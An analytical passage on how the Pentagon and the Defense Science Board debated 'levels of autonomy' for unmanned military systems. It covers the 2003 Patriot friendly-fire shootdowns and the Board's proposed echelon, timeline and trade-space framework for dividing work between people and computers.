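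This makes the adoption of levels understandable, and for contracts they were probably better than having no shared terms. But according to Grabowski and Rajkowski, working groups and steering committees spent several years debating how to define autonomy and its levels.

### The steering council's two relationships

In 2011 the Pentagon made autonomy one of its seven science and technology priorities and set up a steering council for it. Bobby Junker of the Office of Naval Research, who led the council, presented its plans to senior research officials on 14 June. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011) included a slide called "Levels of Autonomy". At the low end, a machine whose path is blocked crashes into the obstacle. A more capable machine notes the obstacle and takes another route. The most capable one, finding every path blocked, explores unknown ground and makes a new map.

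Two slides earlier, however, the council had framed the goal differently, under the title "Two Human-Machine Relationships". In one relationship, the machine supports the person, and the goal was to reduce human control to defining the mission. The ideal was a system that understands what the person intends. In the other, the person supports the machine, and ideally no one would be needed to do so.

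In the search for the launcher, the drones support the mission commander, who wants to say "find the launcher" and have them understand what that involves, including when to give up and look at something else. The vehicle operator mostly supports the drones by watching their fuel, sensors and links. The council wanted the commander to get more out of the machines and the operator's job to disappear, and a single level for the mission would hide that these goals were opposite.

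The council set its deadlines accordingly. By 2016 it wanted to halve the staff needed for command and control over a notional area of 100 square miles. By 2018 it wanted to cover 1,000 square miles without any increase in supporting staff. An auditor could check these figures, unlike a level. For the period beyond 2020, the council returned to the language of levels, describing fully autonomous operations that would need only periodic updates and have a better than 75% chance of success in contested territory.

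Having no supporting staff is a questionable ideal, because the vehicle operator is also the person most likely to notice a misbehaving drone. The council partly recognised this problem. It listed as an obstacle that operators and decision-makers trusted autonomy either too little or too much, and noted that testing and certification dealt with only part of this. Its slides did not explain who would catch the errors once the supporting staff had gone.

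## Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels in 2012

A Defense Science Board task force was already studying the same subject when the Pentagon's steering council presented its plans in June 2011. The under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics had asked for the study in March 2010, writing that "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" might now be possible. The task force finished gathering information in October 2011, and the Board forwarded the final report in July 2012.

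### A request for more autonomy

The under secretary wanted the armed forces to use autonomy more. He asked the task force to find opportunities the services had missed, propose a "more aggressive application of autonomy" and identify obstacles, including "failures of imagination" and constraints carried over from crewed vehicles. The task force also had to consider new weaknesses an enemy might exploit. The under secretary expected a roadmap for realising the battlefield potential of autonomous systems as quickly and efficiently as possible. The request did not address the merits of levels or which functions people ought to keep.

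The task force criticized levels because it thought they were holding autonomy back. It believed that the armed forces were neglecting proven functions such as automatic landing, path planning and the automatic return of a drone that loses its link. Early readers understood the report as a call for more autonomy. FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a summary from the week after the public release, covers that call and the warnings about brittle designs but leaves out the advice on levels.

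Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the task force. Its ten other members included university scientists, three retired generals and admirals, and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. One was David Woods, who, with Dekker, had criticised substitution in 2002. He wrote or co-wrote about 20 of the works in the task force's bibliography, which helps explain why the task force's argument so resembles his. None of the researchers who developed the ten-level scale or the four-stage model was a member or is listed among those who briefed the group.

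The Board only advises, so the Pentagon was free to ignore it. The task force also worded its advice on levels inconsistently. Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a briefing from that June, told officials to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". In the final text, the task force asks the department in one place to abandon the debate over definitions, and in another to abandon the use of levels. A programme office could follow the milder version by ending its arguments about definitions and keeping its existing scale. The Board's covering letter of 19 July recommends the replacement framework without mentioning levels, although the co-chairs are blunt about them in their own letter, which follows it.

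### Five charges against levels

In its section against levels, the task force did not name the studies of levels it had reviewed and cited only a 1992 textbook by Sheridan. Readers therefore have to check its criticisms against the scales themselves.

**Levels direct attention to the computer.** The task force believed that designers should think about how the computer and its supervisor work together, and that levels make them think about the computer alone. This criticism fits the Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels, which list what an aircraft or a group of aircraft can do and leave people out after the first row. It fits the 1978 scale much less well, because nearly every row of that scale describes what passes between the person and the computer. Even so, the person appears there only as someone who chooses, approves, objects or receives a report.

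**Levels suggest that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades.** The task force preferred to describe autonomy as a continuum, running from human control of every decision to a computer that performs many functions under loose supervision. This objection again applies more to the Air Force's scale, which ranks capabilities, than to the 1978 scale, which ranks authority. Authority is different from intelligence, since a simple thermostat acts without asking anyone while an excellent route planner may only offer suggestions.

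Some steps on the scale are more than arbitrary cuts in a continuum, such as the one between a computer that waits for approval and one that doesn't. The task force also had some trouble giving up the old vocabulary. Its chapter on operational benefits describes space systems by "degrees of autonomy (ranging from limited to full autonomy)", while a nearly identical passage in an appendix refers to the cognitive functions allocated to them. Someone seems to have revised only one of the two passages.

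**Levels suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission.** The task force objected that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that people and computers may divide each one differently from moment to moment. The search for the missile launcher illustrates this, since its software was at three numbered levels at once. This is the strongest objection to scoring whole vehicles, but it has little force against scoring single functions, which the four-stage model had done since 2000 and the Pentagon's roadmap had done for armed drones in 2011. The task force itself used levels to make its point, writing that a system can be in more than one level simultaneously. The task force's bibliography omits the paper that introduced the four-stage model.

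**Roadmaps built on levels produce brittle designs that need more staff.** A brittle design works well in expected conditions and fails abruptly outside them. The task force argued that a roadmap of computer functions leaves out less visible functions that a mission depends on. Suppose a contract requires a drone to replan its own route, but doesn't require a display that explains the new route to the team leader or software that detects when the search itself has become pointless. The contractor builds the planner and passes the test. When a new target turns up, the unit needs an extra person to watch the drones and judge whether their routes still serve the commander's purpose.

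The task force argued that levels feed fears of uncontrolled machines. A chart that ends in fully autonomous swarms does seem to imply a future without people in charge. The task force answered that fully autonomous systems do not exist, any more than fully autonomous soldiers do, and that people supervise every system to some degree. But it offered no survey or interviews to show that levels had caused commanders' fears. In one passage it wrote only that the effort to define autonomy "may be contributing" to such fears, and in others it treated the effect as a fact. It also observed that the word "autonomy" by itself makes some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, but it kept the word in its own framework.

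Three of the charges concern the content of the scales, and the table compares them with the scales in use at the time.

| Charge | Autonomous Control Levels | 1978 scale | Four levels of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention goes to the computer | True | Partly true: the person appears, but only to decide or receive reports | Partly true: the names describe the person's role, but the top level was a goal |
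| The scale grades machine intelligence | Largely true | False: it grades authority | Mostly false |
| One level covers a whole vehicle | True | False: it covers one decision | False as the department applied it to armed drones |

### Faulty scales or misused ones

The task force conceded that Sheridan had meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing the state of the interaction between person and machine at a given moment. It said later readers had wrongly inferred that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at a single level, and that the levels are discrete steps of increasing difficulty. It traced this misreading to popular versions of Sheridan's early work for NASA, though the ten levels first appeared in his undersea study with Verplank.

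The task force mainly blamed the planners who turned the vocabulary into milestones, and added that they had ignored research on how functions change during a mission. Neither mistake is a defect in the 1978 table. The table has its own defects, such as mixing permission with reporting in a single sequence, but the task force did not raise that one.

The recommendation to abandon levels goes further than this diagnosis requires. The Pentagon could have kept levels for single functions while banning scores for whole vehicles and roadmaps that treat a higher level as progress. The task force did not discuss this option in its case against levels. The practical argument for a complete ban is that officials who have misread a scale for ten years will probably keep misreading it, and a partial ban would rely on them to read it carefully. But under a complete ban, orders about weapons release lose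 a short way to distinguish approval from veto. Researchers later disagreed about whether the ban justified that loss.

### Did levels cause the failures?

The task force wrote that treating levels as a roadmap "has led to designs that provide specific functions rather than overall resilient capability". Its argument against levels does not support this claim by comparing programmes that wrote levels into their requirements with similar ones that did not, or by tracing a particular brittle function back to a particular milestone. The task force had good evidence of heavy staffing, above all on the Predator, but staffing figures alone do not show what caused it.

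The Predator is an awkward example because it was already flying when planners drew their 2002 chart. The levels cannot have shaped its original design, though they may have influenced later upgrades or diverted research money.

The task force also described several other causes that could have produced the same troubles:

- The services had rushed unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan, and units often first learned to use them in combat.
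- No unmanned, autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before the services released it to the field.
- Spare parts were often unavailable, and the services had no worked-out plans for staffing.
- Contractors owned most of the control software, so the government had to go back to the original developer for every improvement.
- Buyers concentrated on the vehicle and often treated the software as something to add later.

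A unit that receives an untested aircraft without spare parts or proper training will need more people whether or not anyone assigned the aircraft a level. The task force said that other advanced systems rushed into combat had similar problems. It is reasonable to suspect that roadmaps made these problems worse by rewarding functions that looked good on a chart, but the task force showed only that levels and brittle designs existed together.

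The task force had better grounds for saying that levels wasted effort. Its members saw the services, and even groups within one service, spend significant time and money on competing definitions. They gave no total, but Grabowski and Rajkowski, who were outside the task force, described the same years of debate.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The task force also warned that more autonomous platforms can fail in new ways, and wrote that friendly-fire deaths had already shown this. The passage gives no details, but a footnote cites a chapter by John Hawley and Anna Mares on the Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

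*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the Patriot system by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on it in the late 1970s. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks aircraft and missiles, a control station where the crew sits, and launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond closely to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale.

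#### Where the automatic mode came from

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. Safeguard's designers built it to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once its crew had permission to engage, the computer would control most of the battle. Hawley considers this sensible for Safeguard, because few harmless objects would be at that altitude and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of error.

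Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where operators can much more easily mistake one object for another. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, so in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

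The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to take part in every step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known hazards of automated command and control, and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious. He says he did not persuade them. Over the following years, the Army staffed the crews with less experienced people and gave them less training.

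#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men aboard. The Ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

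British investigators found many contributing factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its software recognised anti-radiation missiles by broad criteria based on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met those criteria. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The investigators called this "autonomous" operation, referring to the lack of a direct link to headquarters and not to the automatic mode.

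They also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. An American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns largely to the Army's reliance on automatic operation, but according to the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado chose to launch. If that is right, the computer did not fire automatically, but it contributed decisively by misidentifying the aircraft as a missile, which left a poorly informed crew a minute to reject the classification.

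#### The F-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. They put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. A battery could then select a target but could not shoot at it until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Some time later, interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a newer type that uses its own seeker to find its target as it gets close. With no missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom Arms Control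 Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. He was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had taught them. The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Commanders had previously trusted Patriot too much, but this order effectively took it out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

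#### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005) had investigated Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war years before it considered levels of autonomy. The 2005 task force called the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and probably destroyed every one. It attributed the friendly-fire incidents to poor identification equipment, poor information sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions of that war.

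Patriot's alarms were much less trustworthy than the operators' training suggested, partly because friendly aircraft so heavily outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With that many friendly flights, even rare classification mistakes can make up a large share of engagements. Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, roughly one for every 20,000 friendly flights, but it made only 11 engagements in all, by Hawley's count, so nearly one in five was against a friend.

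The 2005 task force recommended more operator oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, while the 2012 task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. These recommendations are compatible because a commander can want a person to control missile launches and a computer to land drones. A single scale doesn't separate these functions, so it makes the second recommendation look like a reversal of the first.

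#### What Patriot implies about levels

Neither Hawley nor the 2005 task force blames levels of autonomy for the shootdowns. The levels would be hard to blame, because Patriot's automatic mode descends from a system of the early 1970s and the Air Force's levels date from 2000. Patriot is good evidence that automation can be brittle and that buyers can neglect the people who supervise it, but it also suggests that both problems can occur without a roadmap of levels.

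Levels might have helped on the night the battery shot down the F-18. Returning a launcher to ready was much more dangerous in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode, where the battery would still wait for approval. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6. Hawley's main complaint about the design was that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the engagement. He was asking for more intermediate arrangements, which a scale of levels encourages designers to consider.

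However, assigning a level of automation to the launch decision would not have exposed the false label on the Tornado, because the software classified the aircraft before the crew had anything to decide. It also would not have shown that the order to ready the launchers came from battalion headquarters, while the setting that made the order lethal was at the batteries. The 2012 task force was right that designers have to examine each function and the coordination between layers of command, and the F-18 case supports this better than anything in the task force's argument about roadmaps.

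#### Hawley's lessons

Hawley does not oppose highly automated defences. A large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot, so too little trust can also be fatal. He asks for what he calls prudent use, which begins with accepting that the system makes mistakes. Crews should learn from experience which situations it handles well and which need a closer look.

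Operators also need real expertise. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that favoured rote drills over critical thinking, and Hawley argues that such training makes operators brittle in the same way as the software, so that they perform well in the cases they have rehearsed and badly in others. He wants trainers to confront them with hard, ambiguous cases and the Army to keep them in the job long enough to become proficient.

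Hawley also calls for a change in how the Pentagon buys weapons. Its programmes usually fix the requirements at the start and leave most serious testing until the design is nearly finished. If testers then discover that operators cannot supervise the system, it is too late to change much. Hawley wants experienced crews to try out prototypes while engineers can still alter them.

The Army acted on some of this. It accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added checks before an engagement, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

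Hawley is not neutral, since the shootdowns vindicated warnings that the Army had ignored. But he had written those warnings down 11 years earlier, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that they had predicted everything that happened. Even so, he writes that human factors researchers can predict the kinds of error a design will produce much better than how many errors will occur or when.

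Hawley thought the Board's 2012 study was generally very well done, but that it and similar publications understated how hard it is to get people and automation to work together in the field. His experience weakens the Board's assurance that people supervise every autonomous system. American policy had long required "positive human control" of automated air defences, and Hawley found that developers and users often considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. When Patriot shot down the F-18, it had human supervisors at both the battery and the battalion, and one of them, not intending to fire, gave the order that released the missile.

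## The cognitive echelon framework the Board proposed

The Defense Science Board's task force thought that designers were already dividing cognitive work between people and computers, often without examining the consequences. For example, a programme office that buys a drone without automatic landing has decided that a trained pilot will land it and has accepted the cost of the training, even if nobody discussed it. The task force wanted these decisions stated explicitly when a programme writes its requirements, engineers design the system, and officials review it for approval.

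The task force proposed looking at every design in three ways. The echelon view covers the cognitive functions at each layer of command and who performs them. The timeline view does the same for each phase of a mission. The trade space view covers five pairs of goals that a design has to balance. The task force called this a "candidate" framework and offered it as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine. The names were not quite settled either, since the timeline view appears in the summary as the "mission dynamics view."

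### Who does what at each echelon

The three echelons are the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander. The operator's functions include moving the vehicle, using its sensors, managing communications and monitoring the vehicle's condition. The team leader and the commander both plan, but the commander does so on a larger scale. Each echelon can include more people than its title suggests. In their briefing, Murphy and Shields put intelligence analysts and support staff in the commander's echelon, and wrote that "a mix of humans and/or computers" performs each function.

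A higher echelon can be automated while a lower one remains manual. For example, software could match dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets for a mission commander while pilots still flew every aircraft by hand. The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels do not classify this arrangement well because they describe only what the aircraft can do.

The task force also used the echelon view to find missed opportunities. It judged that software for monitoring a vehicle's health, managing communications, planning missions and preparing for contingencies had been proven in laboratories, but that the services underused it. It marked other functions as needing more research because operators could not yet delegate them with confidence.

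The task force's main example of neglected technology was the small reconnaissance drone. Two soldiers often operated each drone, with one flying it and the other watching the raw video. The task force thought that existing software on an ordinary laptop could let one part-time operator handle several. The soldier would tell the system what kind of object to look for and where. The software would work out a flight path from the aircraft's performance, the camera's field of view and the terrain, and alert the soldier when it detected a kind of object it had been programmed to recognise.

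This both shrinks and changes the soldier's job. Naming an object and a search area is closer to a team leader's work, while the software takes over most of the vehicle operator's. The task force did not mention one drawback in this example. A soldier watching raw video might notice something odd that the software has no model of, but a part-time operator waiting for alerts probably would not.

The task force expected coordination between echelons to become more important as individual machines and roles gained autonomy. If a drone replans its route every few minutes, the team leader's picture of the search can go out of date just as often. Poor coordination between echelons also contributed to the F-18 shootdown.

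This concern with people and computers as a unit comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that task force member David Woods helped create. In *Understanding Cognitive Work*, Sanderson (2017) explains that researchers in this field study a "joint cognitive system", which may include several people and intelligent devices along with the tools and rules they use. Woods and his colleagues hold that nobody can understand such work by studying the people, tools and surroundings separately and combining the results.

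A list that assigns each function an owner fits awkwardly with that principle. A designer who filled it in line by line could end up with three Fitts lists, one for each layer of command. The trade space view reduces this risk somewhat because it concerns the whole system's performance.

### The same functions at different times

The task force divided a typical mission into initiation, implementation and termination phases. Before take-off, software can plan routes and prepare responses to possible problems, and people can specify which decisions the machine may make and what limits apply.

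In 2012, many unmanned aircraft could follow a series of waypoints without help during the main part of a mission. The task force wanted software that would also notice when an action had failed or when events had made part of the plan obsolete. At the end of the mission, software could sort the collected data, bring the aircraft home and land it.

Most of the effort up to 2012 had focused on missions that went to plan. Aircraft could follow a route well, but software helped less when a new target appeared, the weather turned or a component failed. The best division of work between people and machines is also likely to change at these moments. For example, a team leader may want to approve every new route in calm conditions but let the drones choose their own when a storm leaves only seconds to react.

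The task force expected people and computers to exchange roles and initiative throughout a mission. Each exchange is a handover, which brings problems of attention and faded skill. A designer can use the timeline view to see when a person will have to take over, but needs other evidence to tell whether that person will be ready.

The time available also depends on the echelon. *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016) describes a concept, developed partly with DARPA funding, for air battles in which people and unmanned aircraft have to work together over unreliable communications. Battle managers make broad decisions over fairly long periods, while a pilot with delegated authority has fewer choices and less time. Planning software that suits a battle manager could be useless in a cockpit, even if it solves the same problem.

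Voshell and colleagues also let roles change. Another member can take over a team if its leader's aircraft is damaged or lost, and one aircraft can belong to several teams with a different role in each. The Board's three tiers can describe any one of these arrangements, but a designer would need a new chart each time the roles changed. Voshell and colleagues presented a design concept and a way of evaluating it, so their work does not show how well crews would cope with so many role changes.

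### The five trade spaces

The task force compared a system's capability to a balloon that autonomy can inflate. If designers ignore any of five trade-offs, the balloon can burst or stop growing.

| Trade space | Goals to balance | Benefit | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimal performance and resilience | More precise results in situations that designers understand | More brittleness |
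| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | Keeping to a wrong plan, or having trouble revising it |
| Impact | Centralised and distributed action | Actions suited to the right echelon | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local and global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, because risk management fits the goals and priorities | Breakdown of collaboration and coordination |

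**Fitness** concerns what happens outside the conditions designers had in mind. An algorithm can only be optimal for a situation that somebody has modelled well. Success within those conditions creates another danger, because commanders start planning to use all of the new capacity and leave nothing in reserve for surprises. The task force's warning signs were occasional surprising breakdowns, higher staffing or training costs than promised, and a gradual rise in the cost of complexity.

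The **plans** trade-off is between a planner's speed and its ability to detect that the plan is wrong. An efficient planner saves computing time by relying on expectations. When searching for a missile launcher, for example, it might consider only places within an hour's drive of the last sighting. If the sighting was mistaken, the drones will search the wrong area. Even if the team leader notices, the planner may be unable to produce a good alternative. Signs of trouble include missed early indicators, plans that no longer match events, and hurried replanning that overlooks important constraints. The task force wanted planners that understood the purpose of a mission and could switch algorithms when a plan ran into difficulty.

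**Impact** is the choice between concentrating action in one unit and spreading it across several. Spreading it lets each unit act on what it knows, but people then have to spend time coordinating the units. Commanders may trust distributed vehicles too much, or trust them too little and leave them unused. Operators may lose track of scattered vehicles and miss the side effects of their own actions. When action is too centralised, people start micromanaging individual aircraft.

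**Perspectives** concerns the balance between close and wide views. A camera zoomed in on a truck may show its markings but miss the rest of the convoy. When a system balances the two views badly, people have to reason slowly, and often wrongly, about things they should have been able to see at a glance. They also struggle to find the interesting events in a growing mass of data.

**Responsibility** is the division of short-term and long-term goals. Ideally, people can trust the vehicle with the goals they give it and concentrate on the mission's purpose. The task force's warning signs were avoidable damage in friendly-fire incidents, too much or too little trust among those monitoring safety, units passing risk or blame to one another, and failures that investigators attribute to human error. Voshell and colleagues describe a related trap in which a person is responsible for a team's errors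 while the automation has the authority to act.

The task force meant this view to help designers predict side effects, but many of its warning signs appear only after a system enters service. By the time investigators examine a friendly-fire incident, the design is years old. Mistrust and over-trust are also both signs of an imbalance, so a design team that sees operators leaving a function unused still has to find out whether the function is flawed or the operators misjudge it.

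### Where the five trade-offs came from

The Defense Science Board's report defines impact and perspectives inconsistently. The list that introduces the trade spaces defines impact as making near and distant information visible, and perspectives as concentrating action or spreading it across units. The table and detailed discussion that follow reverse these definitions. The briefing by Murphy and Shields matches the table, so the writers almost certainly swapped the definitions in the list by mistake.

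The five trade-offs probably come from *Beyond Simon's Slice* (Hoffman and Woods, 2011), an essay on the trade-offs that limit "macrocognitive work systems". In these systems, people and intelligent machines depend on each other almost continuously as they make sense of events, replan, think ahead and coordinate. The essay appeared in November 2011, a month after the task force finished gathering information, and is in the task force's bibliography. However, the only footnote in the discussion of trade spaces cites a different article, by Murphy and Woods. The link to the essay is inferred from the shared author, the subject, the timing and the number of trade-offs, which together make a strong case.

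In *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs*, Woods and colleagues (2013) go further than the task force and describe such trade-offs as hard limits on adaptive systems of any type. If they are right, better software may make a search both faster and more resilient, but designers will eventually have to give up some of one to get more of the other. They add that theorists are still trying to reduce the many known trade-offs to one or a few, so five is not a settled number. The task force claimed only that its five often dominate performance once a system is in use. That is enough for a checklist, which programme managers can use without accepting the theory.

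### The Predator figures

The task force illustrated three of the trade spaces with figures on drone operations, two of them explicitly about the Predator, but cited no source alongside them. Its list of briefings includes one from Creech Air Force Base, the hub of the Air Force's drone operations, and one from General Atomics, which makes the Predator. The figures may have come from those briefings, but without a reference, readers can't check the calculations.

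#### 170 people per patrol

To illustrate fitness, the task force wrote that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one combat air patrol. It blamed a change in how the services used drones. They had expected to fly about 20 orbits for reconnaissance and finding targets, but now faced demand for 85 to provide continuous sensor coverage.

An orbit means 24 hours of coverage, so the 170 people would presumably work in shifts. Other figures in the report make that number seem plausible. About a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones processed sensor data, which would be about 57 of the 170. An appendix gives 19 analysts per orbit, and three shifts of 19 also make 57. But the task force did not say whether all 19 were on duty at once, so the match may be a coincidence.

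The demand for 85 orbits is harder to reconcile with the appendix, which puts the Air Force at fewer than 60, with a goal of 65 by 2013. The larger figure may include other services or requests that nobody could meet. In any case, flying four times as many patrols explains why the services needed more people in total, but not why each patrol needed 170. To show that brittleness was responsible, the task force would have needed staffing figures per patrol from before and after the mission changed.

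#### 30% more analysts and 5% of the data

To illustrate perspectives, the task force wrote that growth in the Predator's data had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached dismounted soldiers. It did not say how long the increase took or what share of the data these soldiers should receive. Some of the data was meant for other people, and dismounted soldiers have little use for hours of video of an empty road, so 5% might be too little, enough or too much.

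The example also fits the argument poorly. The task force had promised cases in which adding autonomy produced unintended consequences, but more cameras and flying hours generate more data whoever is in control. The shortage of analysts seems to result more from automating too little at a higher echelon, where people still sorted the video largely by hand. The task force wrote that new wide-area sensors would require up to 2,000 analysts per orbit, about a hundred times as many as in 2012. That projection assumes analysts would keep working the same way, which the task force considered unsustainable.

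#### 30% of operating costs

The last figure concerns responsibility. According to the task force, "30% of the costs of operating the Predator could be reduced" if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. This could mean that the total cost would fall by 30%, or that automation could reduce, by an unstated amount, expenses that make up 30% of the total. The task force did not mention the cost of buying and maintaining the landing system, which would have to be subtracted from any savings.

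Whether to automate landing is a decision about one function at the lowest echelon, and it has no obvious connection to balancing short-term and long-term goals. It better illustrates the echelon view, where a designer could ask how useful the pilots' time would be on other tasks.

The figures are reasonable evidence that drones needed a great many people, but weak evidence for the trade spaces, because the task force was explaining problems that everyone already knew about. A designer who used the five trade spaces before the Predator entered service might have predicted the flood of data or worried about something else.

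### The search for the launcher, by echelon and phase

In the search for the missile launcher, the link to one of three drones fails at about the time a report of a new target arrives. The grid below fills in the echelon and timeline views for that mission. The division of work is invented but follows the software settings used earlier for this example.

| Echelon | Start | Main part, before the failure | Main part, after the failure | End |
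|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | Sets the priorities, using software that shows which aircraft are free | Follows the wider situation while software filters reports | Decides whether a drone should leave the search for the new target; software lists the options | Decides whether to continue the search with other aircraft |
| Team leader | Approves a search plan that software proposes, and checks the lost-link response | Watches for signs that the plan no longer fits; software tracks progress | Approves a new division of the area; decides whether the lost drone's ground counts as searched | Reviews the gaps in coverage that software has marked |
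| Vehicle operator | Checks the drones; software handles take-off | Judges shapes that software has marked; software flies the drones and steers the cameras | Does the same for two drones and estimates where the third is; the third flies home by a stored response | Keeps a runway clear for the third drone; software lands all three |

The link failure happens at the lowest echelon, but most of the new decisions are higher up. The two working drones fly and steer their cameras much as before. The team leader, however, now has to decide whether the part of its area that the third drone covered counts as searched, because some of the images may still be on board. If the planning software treats that ground as searched, the launcher could be in a gap that nobody plans to revisit. If it treats the ground as unsearched, the other drones will waste time repeating the work.

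A designer who had assigned level 5 to the choice of new routes could easily miss this. The team leader would get a proposal and approve it, as level 5 requires, without knowing what the software had assumed about the missing images. Listing the functions for this phase makes the omission easier to spot, though someone still has to think of the missing function.

The grid also points a reviewer back to the start of the mission. The team leader's last chance to check the third drone's stored response was before take-off. A return route that is safe on most days might cross the area where the other two drones are searching.

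Decisions in two different rows can also conflict. The team leader may approve a plan that divides the search area between two drones just as the mission commander decides to send one of them to the new target. Half the area is then unwatched, even though both people did their jobs properly and the software worked. The designers could make the planner wait for the commander's decision, which would cause a delay, or have it also prepare a plan for one drone. The echelon view places the two decisions side by side, but a designer who fills in each cell separately could still overlook the conflict.

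The trade spaces raise different concerns about the same events. A plan that uses every minute of both drones' flying time covers the most ground, but one with some slack makes it easier to release a drone for the new target. Two drones can cover the area of three only by looking less closely or taking longer. The commander also has to weigh a target that may disappear within minutes against the longer-term aim of the search. These trade-offs give the designers a good idea of what her display needs to show, though they don't settle what she should do. A list of available responses is not much help unless it also shows how each would set back the search.

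### What the framework leaves undecided

The Defense Science Board's task force gave designers no rule for choosing who should perform a function. In the grid, software proposes the new search plan and the team leader approves it. Another designer could let the software apply the plan at once, or have the team leader draw it up alone, and could present a complete grid to a review board in either case. The procedure that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published with their four-stage model in 2000 also required judgement, but it took designers through a series of tests towards an upper and a lower limit on automation.

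The trade spaces could have narrowed the choice if the task force had known how to measure them. It wrote that balancing optimal performance against resilience would require a formal measure of brittleness. Murphy and Shields similarly called for new ways to quantify design trades, coordination overhead and resilience. Without those measures, an official reviewing a design can ask whether the team considered brittleness but can hardly reject it as too brittle. The task force still wanted officials to use the framework when deciding whether to approve a programme, where it mainly helps them catch functions that nobody has assigned.

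Cognitive systems engineering offers a partial remedy by treating each allocation as a hypothesis to test. According to Sanderson, the evidence should come from qualified people facing realistic demands with tools like those they use at work. For their air-battle concept, Voshell and colleagues proposed testing whether operators could use the displays, whether the displays supported good decisions, and whether simplifying the work had left people less able to anticipate events. They planned to test these by adding complications to simulated missions. A team could similarly test the search for the launcher by cutting the link at an awkward moment and watching whether anyone asks about the missing images.

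Such tests are expensive, and a design team cannot run one for every cell of every possible grid, so it needs a way to judge beforehand which functions a computer is likely to handle well. The echelons help little with this because they describe how much a person is responsible for, not whether the work requires practised skill, a stored rule or reasoning about something new.

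## Dividing tasks by skills, rules and knowledge, 1983 to today

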